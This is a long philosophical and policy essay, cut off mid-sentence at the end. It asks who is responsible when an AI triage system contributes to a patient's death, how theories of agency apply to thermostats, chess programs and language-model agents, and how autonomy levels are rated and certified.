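# Agency and Responsibility in AI Systems: What Can Be Ascribed, to Whom, and How It Is Measured

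## What responsibility means and who might bear it

Responsibility for AI concerns who must answer for the harm when an artificial intelligence system contributes to a decision that harms someone. Such systems now help to rank patients, assess borrowers and drive cars. Usually several parties might be responsible, including the company that built the system, the organisation that put it to use, the employee who followed its recommendation and, some people would add, the system itself. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers who write about the problem often mean different things by "responsible". For example, a company can cause a death without deserving blame for it, and can owe money for a death even when it did nothing wrong.

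In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system that ranks waiting patients by urgency, based on their symptoms and vital signs. The company that built the system knew that it underrates the urgency of patients with unusual symptoms, but did not warn its customers. The hospital could have tested the system on its own past patients before using it, but did not. One night a woman arrives with a heart attack whose only signs are nausea and an aching jaw. The system ranks her near the bottom of the queue. The triage nurse, who can move any patient up, accepts the ranking, and the woman dies in the waiting room.

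Most of this scenario is ordinary. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating medical AI, reports that of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, only 61% check the models' accuracy locally and 44% check for bias. It also describes a model from the records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an outside test, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, far below the advertised figure. The death, however, is invented. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found that AI triage tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, but no study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage.

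### The parties

The company in this case is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The hospital is the operator, the organisation that deploys the system in its own work. The nurse is both the user, because he acts on the system's output, and the supervisor, because the hospital relies on him to watch the rankings and step in. Roles can be divided differently in other cases. For example, a hospital that trained its own system would be both developer and operator.

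*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". The Act also uses "operator", but as a broader term that includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. None of these terms refers specifically to the nurse. *Article 26* covers his role by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

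A triage system of this kind would count as high-risk, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists emergency patient triage. The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Under the draft Commission guidelines described in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), some triage systems can also be medical devices, so the date for a triage system may depend on its classification.

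### Who is responsible, for what, and in which sense

"Who was responsible for the patient's death?" combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence may be an output the system produced or failed to produce, a decision, act or omission by a person or institution, or a consequence of any of these. So the nurse might be responsible for accepting the ranking and the developer for keeping quiet, which leaves open whether either is responsible for the death.

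Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports that the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI expresses similar distinctions as everyday questions. The table adds accountability, which many writers conflate with blame.

| Sense | Everyday question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
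| Causal responsibility | What made this happen? | Having contributed to the outcome |
| Role responsibility | Whose job was it? | A task or duty that comes with a position |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame or praise? | Control and knowledge; for blame, also falling short of a duty or standard |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | Whatever the relevant law demands, sometimes without fault |
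| Accountability | Who must explain? | An authority entitled to ask |

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to ascribe, because an actor need only be *a* cause. Porter and colleagues suggest using the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions. This test handles complicated cases better than asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the triage system had two separate faults, either of which would have pushed the patient to the bottom of the queue. She would still have died if only one fault had been removed, so the simpler test would count neither as a cause. Under the NESS test both are causes, because each completes a set of conditions that would have been enough without the other fault.

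By this test, the system and the nurse are both causes of the death. Porter and colleagues nonetheless hold that nobody can properly blame the system, because it is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose to act otherwise. They assume this more than they argue for it, and other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that such systems lack consciousness or understanding. Likewise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes that a young child can cause an accident without being morally responsible for it.

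Accident investigators sometimes avoid the word "cause" because it is so strongly linked to blame. Porter and colleagues mention guidance from NHS England that told investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word at all. This seems an overreaction. If being a cause is only one of several conditions for blame, an investigator can list the ranking, the silence, the skipped test and the nurse's acceptance as causes and leave open who, if anyone, was at fault.

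Role responsibility is mostly forward-looking. It covers tasks, moral duties and legal duties, but on Porter and colleagues' account the system can have only tasks, so it can be assigned to rank patients without owing them anything. For people and institutions, they ask whether a role is clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. The nurse's role may not be achievable. Triage nurses have three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, so an instruction to double-check every ranking might be impossible to follow on a busy night. *What's my role* (2024) lists problems in how roles are set up: responsibilities can be unassigned, duplicated or never communicated. For example, nobody would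 be responsible for testing the system on patients like the hospital's own if the hospital assumed that the developer had done it and the developer assumed that the hospital would.

### Control and knowledge

Blame requires more than causing harm or holding a post. Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces back at least to Aristotle. The control condition concerns whether the person was acting freely. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition concerns whether she was aware of what she was doing and its possible consequences.

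A person can be part of the cause of harm without being to blame, either because he lacked control or because he had no way to know the relevant facts. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable Ming vase while walking down a friend's hall. If a running child crashed into him and sent him stumbling, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind a door that he opened, he had no way to know it was there.

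Porter and colleagues put the conditions in practical terms. The actor must have been able, in practice, to choose not to cause the outcome, and must have been able reasonably to foresee it. They call an actor who meets both conditions an author of the outcome, and it makes sense to ask that actor for reasons. Blame also requires that the actor failed to meet a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care. A nurse who knowingly keeps one patient waiting to save a sicker one is an author of the delay but is not to blame for it.

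There is a strong case for holding the developer responsible, because it knew about the flaw and could have sent a warning. It would be a weak excuse that the developer never foresaw this patient or this heart attack. A company that sells software for ranking emergency patients would almost certainly know that a patient ranked too low might die, and that is enough on either of two views about how specific foresight must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), some philosophers require a belief that an event of exactly this kind could follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt.

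The nurse is harder to judge. He had some control because he could have moved the patient up, but he had only a few minutes for each patient. Nobody had told him about the flaw. His responsibility depends largely on whether a competent nurse would have suspected a heart attack from nausea and an aching jaw without the system's help. If so, he could have foreseen the danger without knowing anything about the software.

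Suppose the override function was broken that night and the nurse, who did not know this, never tried it. He could not have moved the patient up the ranking. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person who acts for his own reasons can be responsible even when he could not have done otherwise. That makes it plausible to blame the nurse for accepting the ranking without scrutiny. It is much less plausible to blame him for the death, because he could not have prevented it by using the override. The practical test that Porter and colleagues propose would clear him of responsibility for the death unless he had another way to get help.

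The hospital's excuse is that it did not know the system underrated unusual symptoms, but it did not know because it had skipped the local test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which John, who works at a gym, presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and does not fully excuse him. Holly Smith calls such an earlier failure a "benighting act", and skipping the local test looks like one.

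Some philosophers, such as Michael Zimmerman, think that this only pushes the problem back. They argue that the hospital is to blame for skipping the test only if its managers knew at the time that skipping it was wrong. If the managers sincerely thought the test was a formality, their blame has to come from a still earlier act that they knew was wrong. If they didn't know that act was wrong either, it has to come from one before that. Often no such act can be found, and the managers are excused. Critics reply that this view excuses far too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to be at fault even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy. Critics also object that the view would let people escape blame by deliberately not thinking about what they are doing.

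The critics have the stronger argument about organisations. If responsibility required conscious awareness of a risk, a hospital could avoid responsibility by never testing its systems. Porter and colleagues adopt a standard that prevents this, reasonable foreseeability. They also treat an institution's moral agency as reducible to that of its members, so blaming the hospital ultimately means blaming the people who let the system go live untested.

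### Paying and explaining without blame

Legal liability can follow moral fault closely. In a common law country, the usual claim against the hospital would be negligence, which requires that the hospital owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. A hospital that loses such a case over the skipped test has probably also done something morally wrong.

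Suppose instead that the hospital ran the test and trained its staff well, but the nurse was careless anyway. The family may still recover damages from the hospital under vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer answer for wrongs that its employees commit at work. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) quotes a statement of the rule under which the employer owes the employee's "entire share" of the responsibility. The hospital then pays without being morally at fault. *What's my role* notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without even having contributed to the harm. This seems to conflict with Porter and colleagues' summary, where causation is a necessary condition of liability. The two are consistent if the condition is that the employee caused the harm, even when the employer is liable for it.

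Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, affects the developer in a similar way. The EU applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a developer could owe compensation for a defect it didn't know about. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* argues that strict liability is unjust in criminal law because a conviction can condemn someone who is not at fault. This objection is weaker against damages, which can compensate a family without condemning anyone.

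Someone can also be at fault without being liable. If the nurse had distrusted the ranking and saved the patient, the developer's silence would have been just as wrong, but there would have been no harm on which to base a negligence claim.

Accountability is a separate concept, which Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) define in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* as an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and justify it. The authority, which they call a forum, asks questions and passes judgment. After the death, the nurse might have to account to the hospital's inquiry, and the hospital to a regulator, even though neither has yet been found at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* also separates accountability from blame, using the example of a driver who hits a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can demand an explanation at once but should hold off on blame,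 because the driver may have swerved to miss a child.

Accountability here means a duty to explain, but Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, which an explanation may lead to. The system may be able to display which symptoms lowered a ranking, but it has no duty to do so. If anyone owes the family that information, it is the developer or the hospital.

### Two separate questions

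*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a rule of thumb for older machines. People hold the operator responsible, and sometimes turn to the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. This settles many cases, but it is hard to apply to the triage system. The developer trained the system on examples, and nobody specified how it should rank a heart attack that looks like an upset stomach, so its ranking of such a case could not depart from a specification.

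Cases like this have led some philosophers to speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) accepts that an AI system can have a degree of agency, but argues that attributing agency to it "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". The paper thus rejects an inference that such cases tempt people to make, that the humans around a system are less to blame because the system itself made the decision. It points out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, even though the employee is an agent.

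Whether the triage system is an agent, something that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, is therefore a separate question from who is responsible for what it does. The two questions are still related, because the more a system does without a person choosing or approving each step, the harder it may be to find a nurse, manager or engineer who had enough control and knowledge to deserve the blame.

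## What makes a system an agent

Philosophers disagree about which systems are agents partly because they start from different examples, such as an adult acting for a reason or a bacterium swimming towards food. The example they choose largely determines what they conclude about machines.

Four machines illustrate the differences. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is too cold, a chess program picks moves, and the hospital's triage system ranks patients. The fourth is a language-model agent, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it) inside software that lets it plan and act with tools in a repeated loop. For example, the hospital could tell such an agent to find beds for tonight's admissions. The agent would read the bed records, message the wards and change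 its plan if a ward refused.

### Acting for a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has done both, but only turning on the light was intentional. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, and a reason typically combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it.

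The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" rules out flukes. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action calls causal theories of this kind possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action.

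Whether a machine is an agent under this theory depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Most of the theory's defenders are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states with the right content and can reason from them. A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature, but it can't combine that state with anything else to work out what to do. The triage system turns symptoms into a score and does no further reasoning. A chess program represents positions and compares moves, but it is doubtful that these representations are beliefs. Whether the bed-finding agent has beliefs is still disputed.

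Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentions makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. A spider, for example, seems to do things, whether or not it has beliefs.

### Minimal agency

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, starts with single cells. It argues that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity). A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds and repairs its own membrane, drives its own movement, and will die if it does this badly enough. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from an individual whose body produces them, but they are not actions because they follow no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits, but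 the mother is the one acting.

Being an active source is difficult to define. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Barandiaran and colleagues instead describe the state of the system, S, and the state of its environment, E, with a pair of equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Each state changes in response to the other, under a set of conditions Q, and so far the two sides are on a par. A further equation breaks the symmetry:

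Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

During some interval T, the system's own state changes some of the conditions it is in. For example, a diver at the edge of a cliff uses her muscles to jump, which puts her in free fall. A person who slips off the same cliff falls in almost the same way, but did not cause the change from solid ground to free fall.

A thermostat arguably passes this test, since it alters how heat flows into the room. It fails the other two because people decide where the device ends and the rest of the house begins, and they choose the temperature. The thermostat is no worse off if the room stays cold. The chess program and the triage system fail for the same reasons.

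In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and reach the same conclusion. A model does not produce or maintain itself, and its goals come from its training and its instructions. Running the model does not change it, and the only record it has of earlier steps is the text that the software feeds back in. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to rely on notes and photographs. The bed-finding agent does best on interactional asymmetry, since it keeps going through many steps, but a person has to start it. A machine that had to act to keep itself in existence might still qualify as an agent, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition is not restricted to living things.

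### The intentional stance

When we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system, we suppose that it has certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. For example, a player who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will protect its queen. Even a thermostat is a rudimentary case, because we can predict that it will turn on the heating by supposing that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is colder.

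Many people find this too generous, since it seems to make agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the method but argues that if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List's test is also stricter, since it requires that we regard a system as making choices only if doing so is clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks the thermostat and the chess computer both fail this test. The chess computer, for example, can be described as a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next.

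That conclusion seems hasty for the chess computer. The only way to write out such a rule for a strong program is to describe how it scores moves, and List concedes in a footnote that a rule that relies on the scoring may not eliminate the goal. He would also accept a complex AI system as an agent if explaining it without goals were practically infeasible. By that standard, a strong chess program has a fair claim to being an agent.

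Even on Dennett's terms, the triage system is a weaker candidate for agency than the chess program. If we assume that it wants the sickest patients seen first and knows some medicine, we correctly predict that it ranks crushing chest pain near the top. But we also predict that it recognizes a heart attack from nausea and an aching jaw, and it doesn't. The developer's description, that the system underrates unusual symptoms, lets us predict better without attributing goals to it.

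By contrast, anyone can predict that the bed-finding agent will try another ward when one refuses, even though nobody could work this out by inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model.

### Dung's profile

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the single question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions of agency. A system can score high on some and low on others.

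| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, so attributing goals helps to predict it | It chooses actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes |
| Autonomy | It starts its own activity | It also learns, and can develop goals its designer did not intend |
| Efficacy (direct impact) | It controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | It acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
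| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality (acting for reasons) | It has beliefs that it can combine and revise | It can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

Dung holds that a system must be goal-directed to be an agent. A pocket calculator has no goal, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. A thermostat arguably has one, because it brings the temperature back after somebody opens a window. It also acts on the room directly, but it does not learn or plan.

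Dung lists a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness. Whether the engine can plan depends on its history, because Dung requires a planner to have *learned* what is useful for what. A program that taught itself by playing would qualify, but one whose designers wrote in the value of every piece might not, even if the two made identical moves.

The triage system is closest to the calculator. It takes in symptoms and assigns a place in the queue, and if the nurse moves a patient up, it does nothing to move the patient back down. Dung is not entirely consistent here, having also credited large language models with the goal of predicting text accurately. One could similarly credit the triage system with the goal of ranking patients accurately, but the reason for excluding the calculator seems the better guide.

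The triage system's direct impact, which Dung calls efficacy, depends on how the hospital sets it up. The system lacks even minimal efficacy if it only shows the nurse a list and he decides whom to call, but it has some if it calls patients automatically unless he steps in. The hospital can make the same software more of an agent by changing a setting, and the hospital would be responsible for that decision as it would for any other change to how it treats patients.

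The bed-finding agent has goals, makes plans and, if it can reserve beds without approval, acts directly. It scores lower on autonomy because it waits to be given a task. Dung argues that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. It is unclear whether the bed-finding agent acts for reasons.

The accounts therefore disagree most about the most capable machine, the bed-finding software. It counts as an agent on Dennett's test and probably on List's, and it scores well on most of Dung's dimensions, but on the biological account it is less of an agent than a bacterium. The two sides could agree about everything the software does and still disagree about whether an agent needs a stake in its own survival. Dung's profile is the most useful of these accounts for questions about harm, because it covers features that an operator can check and often change.

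### Whether language models have beliefs

Whether the bed-finding agent counts as an agent under the standard theory depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. Recent work is divided on this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines several theories of belief and desire and concludes that many of them imply that language agents can have both. One is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations. Language agents fit it unusually well because they store their plans and observations as English sentences. The conclusion is easiest to reach under functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Barandiaran and Almendros reject functionalism but agree that, if one accepts it, it is hard to deny that such systems are agents.

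*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words really are about things, because the model produces them by using a correspondence between its internal states and the world. According to the paper, even if this argument is correct, it leaves open whether the model uses the correspondence intentionally, so it can't show that the model has a mind.

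Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues most forcefully against agency in AI systems. His main distinction is between intrinsic intentionality, where a state means something to the system that has it, and derived intentionality, where people supply the meaning. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the weather only because people read it that way, and a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet argues that language models also have only derived intentionality. Their training rewards them for matching statistical patterns in text, and they generate each word by sampling from a set of probabilities. In his view, this involves no commitment to anything they produce.

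The point about training is weaker than it looks. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might form beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. List also cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably track places and dates. Keshet's technical description is also out of date in one respect. He says that models do not learn from their own sampled output, but Barandiaran and Almendros describe reinforcement learning, now common, in which a model generates chains of reasoning and training rewards the better ones. Keshet would reply that the result is still statistical selection. But describing a model in statistical terms doesn't show that it lacks reasons, just as describing people's neurons firing doesn't show that people lack them.

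Suppose the records show that bed 12 is free, a ward sister writes back to the bed-finding agent that there is still a patient in it, and the agent marks the bed as occupied and looks elsewhere. By the thermometer test, this is much more like correcting a mistake than like a thermometer malfunctioning. Keshet could answer that none of it means anything *to the agent*. Competent bed-finding could not change his mind, because he holds that behaving just as a person would is not enough to establish such meaning. The agent seems to have states that function as beliefs about beds, but its performance alone can't show whether they mean anything to it.

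### The argument that AI systems are only tools

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense because agency requires an intention of one's own. People set an AI system's purposes, and its makers and operators modify it if it fails to serve those purposes. Rehak therefore considers it a tool, even if a very complicated one. In Rehak's account, agency also requires an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility.

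The argument depends heavily on what makes an intention one's own. Choosing the source of one's aims can't be a requirement, because people don't choose theirs either. Evolution gave us hunger, and our parents and schools gave us much of the rest. List points out that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that shaped one's character, and that judges never require such control when they hold someone responsible.

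A defender of the argument could say instead that an aim is mine if I endorse it. Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents because they care about which desires move them and can want to be rid of a desire. The bed-finding agent may lack this capacity, but so do dogs and babies. Frankfurt was distinguishing persons from other agents, so lacking it would not make the bed-finding agent a mere tool.

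The biological account offers a better answer. A bacterium's norms are its own because it will die if it fails to meet them, whereas the bed-finding agent has nothing comparable at stake. However, Dung objects that a theory of agency should not rule out machines because of their material or origin, since it would then have to deny agency to a machine that worked exactly as a person does. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside, as long as the individual adopts them and succeeds or fails by them. So even on their account, an outside origin alone does not disqualify an aim.

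Learned subgoals are a harder case for the claim that people set all of an AI system's purposes. The hospital told the agent to find beds, and the agent worked out for itself that it should get a particular ward to discharge two patients before noon. Rehak argues that "autonomous" systems are merely flexible about means, while people still fix the goals and rules. That is true of the bed-finding agent, but also of a human bed manager doing the same job, and she is plainly an agent. Unlike the system, she has aims outside the job, such as getting home, and she could refuse an instruction or resign. This suggests that the AI agent's aims differ from hers in degree, being narrower and more dependent on other people.

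Rehak's further requirements do less to support the conclusion. The findings about places and dates count against the claim that AI systems have no internal representations. Rehak also requires that different outcomes be possible, and says that AI systems are deterministic except where developers build in randomness. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A full description of the computer's circuits may allow only one next step, while a description of the agent's task and the state of the wards leaves open which ward it will message first. List also cites a survey in which nearly 60% of philosophers considered free will compatible with determinism. Randomness doesn't help either side because, as Keshet agrees, a random choice is no more the system's own than a determined one.

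List and Dung both define agency without mentioning consciousness, though Dung admits that it is controversial whether a system can act on reasons without being conscious. Making responsibility part of the definition is harder to defend because, as List notes, great apes make choices and we don't hold them morally responsible. If "agent" means "responsible agent", Rehak is right that current AI systems are not agents, but this doesn't contradict people who call them agents in a sense that doesn't require responsibility.

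Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes from this that we should think of machine agency as a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the animal wakes itself up. But if the bed-finding agent works through the night on one instruction typed at six in the evening, we can infer little from that prompt about what the agent is doing at three in the morning.

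The tool argument is convincing about the triage system, which has no aims worth speaking of, and much less so about the bed-finding agent.

### Calling a system an agent without excusing anyone

Rehak is partly motivated by a practical worry that talk of AI agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use these systems. Chan and colleagues shared that worry in 2023 but drew the opposite conclusion. They deliberately used the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They quote a version of this view from Johnson and Verdicchio, who hold that designers control how the machines they build behave.

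Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine picks the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system does both when given only the topic, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. Chan and colleagues argue that people who think AI agency is impossible will fail to notice when they give up decisions in this way. They compare the arrangement to the principal-agent relationship in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with different information and incentives. The principal still has responsibility for the task after delegating it.

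Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) take the idea further in *The Digital Gorilla*, treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. They call this a functional claim, which doesn't require AI systems to be persons or to be conscious. But they also say that what these systems bring about is not "fully attributable to any single human actor". Rehak's warning has some force here, because a hospital could quote that line in its own defence.

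The comparison with delegation makes it harder for the hospital to avoid responsibility. People at the hospital decided to hand the search for beds to the agent and what it could do without approval. The hospital can be asked to justify both decisions, however much agency the software has.

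## Measuring autonomy and goal-directedness

Autonomy and goal-directedness need separate measurements, because a system can have a lot of one and none of the other. Goal-directedness is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal. Software that picks hospital staff at random for drug tests can run for years without anyone approving its choices, but supposing that it has a goal doesn't help us predict whom it will pick next. Researchers mostly use judgment to rate autonomy on scales, but they have formulas for measuring goal-directedness.

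### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy, efficacy (a system's power to affect its surroundings) and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. *Nature* published the framework in August 2026 under the title *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

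| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; a person directly oversees the rest | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks; a person must be ready to take over | Limited effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal, pursued through a complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
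| 3 | Does most tasks; needs a person's input for critical decisions | Limited physical effects, substantial ones through people, or control of a simulation | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or very large ones through people | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
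| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Near-complete control of physical surroundings | Also generates its own goals | Every human cognitive task |

The grid of efficacy scores amounts to simple addition. A system gets one, two or three points for how much it can change its environment. It gets no extra points if that environment is a simulation, one if it affects the world only through people, and two if it acts on physical things directly. A system that can only observe gets zero in every type of environment.

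Two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles show why they don't add the four dimensions together. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's chatbot from 2022, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3 on the same dimensions. The chatbot handles more kinds of task, so a regulator who looked only at generality would worry more about it, even though the car drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel.

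These ratings are judgments, and careful people could disagree about them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking goals into subgoals, but they also write that it lacks the reasoning to do this for complicated requests. They describe the efficacy scores as heuristics that need refinement for each sector.

The hospital's triage system would rate about 1 for autonomy, since it automates a single task, and perhaps 2 for efficacy, since it affects patients only through the nurse. The scale deducts a point from efficacy when a system acts only through a person, however carefully that person checks its output. The deduction is reasonable if the nurse examines each ranking, but much less so if he has a few minutes per patient and accepts almost every ranking.

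### The role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers designed it to operate without user involvement. It names each of five levels after the user's role. An "operator" in this paper is a user who steers the work, not an organisation such as the hospital. The table applies the levels to the bed-finding agent and the bed manager who uses it.

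| Level | User's role | How the search for beds would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the search and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the ward records |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the wards between them, and she can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the search but asks for her views, such as which patients to move first |
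| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or about to take a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene |

The hospital could run the same model with the same tools at any of these levels. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the manager before every action, and a weak agent has high autonomy if it does simple sums unsupervised. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical systems, draws the same distinction. It calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal by planning, using tools and adapting, and treats the degree of human control separately.

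The hospital therefore can't excuse itself by saying that the software it bought had become autonomous. Somebody chose the level at which it runs.

A setting can be trusted only so far. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes what an agent's design makes possible from what it is permitted to do and what it actually does. An agent might be able to rewrite its own configuration but have permission only for routine tasks, like an employee whose account has administrator powers he never uses. The article classifies agents by capability because nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will hold a capable agent back. To assign responsibility, we need to know both the agent's permissions, which show what the hospital authorised, and its capability, which shows what the hospital should have guarded against.

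A version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that it behaves at a certain level and no higher, and the outside body would test that claim privately. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. For example, if the hospital gave the bed-finding agent the power to cancel operations, its old certificate would lapse.

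Feng and colleagues suggest an assisted evaluation, which sets an agent's autonomy level by the least user involvement it needs to reach a required success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if it reaches that rate. If it falls short, a standby user starts to approve and reject its actions, then to give advice, and so on until it passes.

This procedure seems to test whether an agent needs help rather than whether it asks for it. Suppose a version of the bed-finding agent never consults anyone and reserves the wrong bed a third of the time. It would fail the test alone and pass only with a user's advice, so it would be rated level 3. In the hospital, it would behave like a level 5 agent that often makes mistakes. A certificate that sets a maximum level needs a test of whether the agent stops and waits, including when it is wrongly confident.

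Requiring a user's approval can also do little to reduce risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent able to earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click, and they worry that users may approve without checking.

### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known measurements of AI agents are in hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from METR, an evaluation non-profit. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In a January update, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight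 hours or more.

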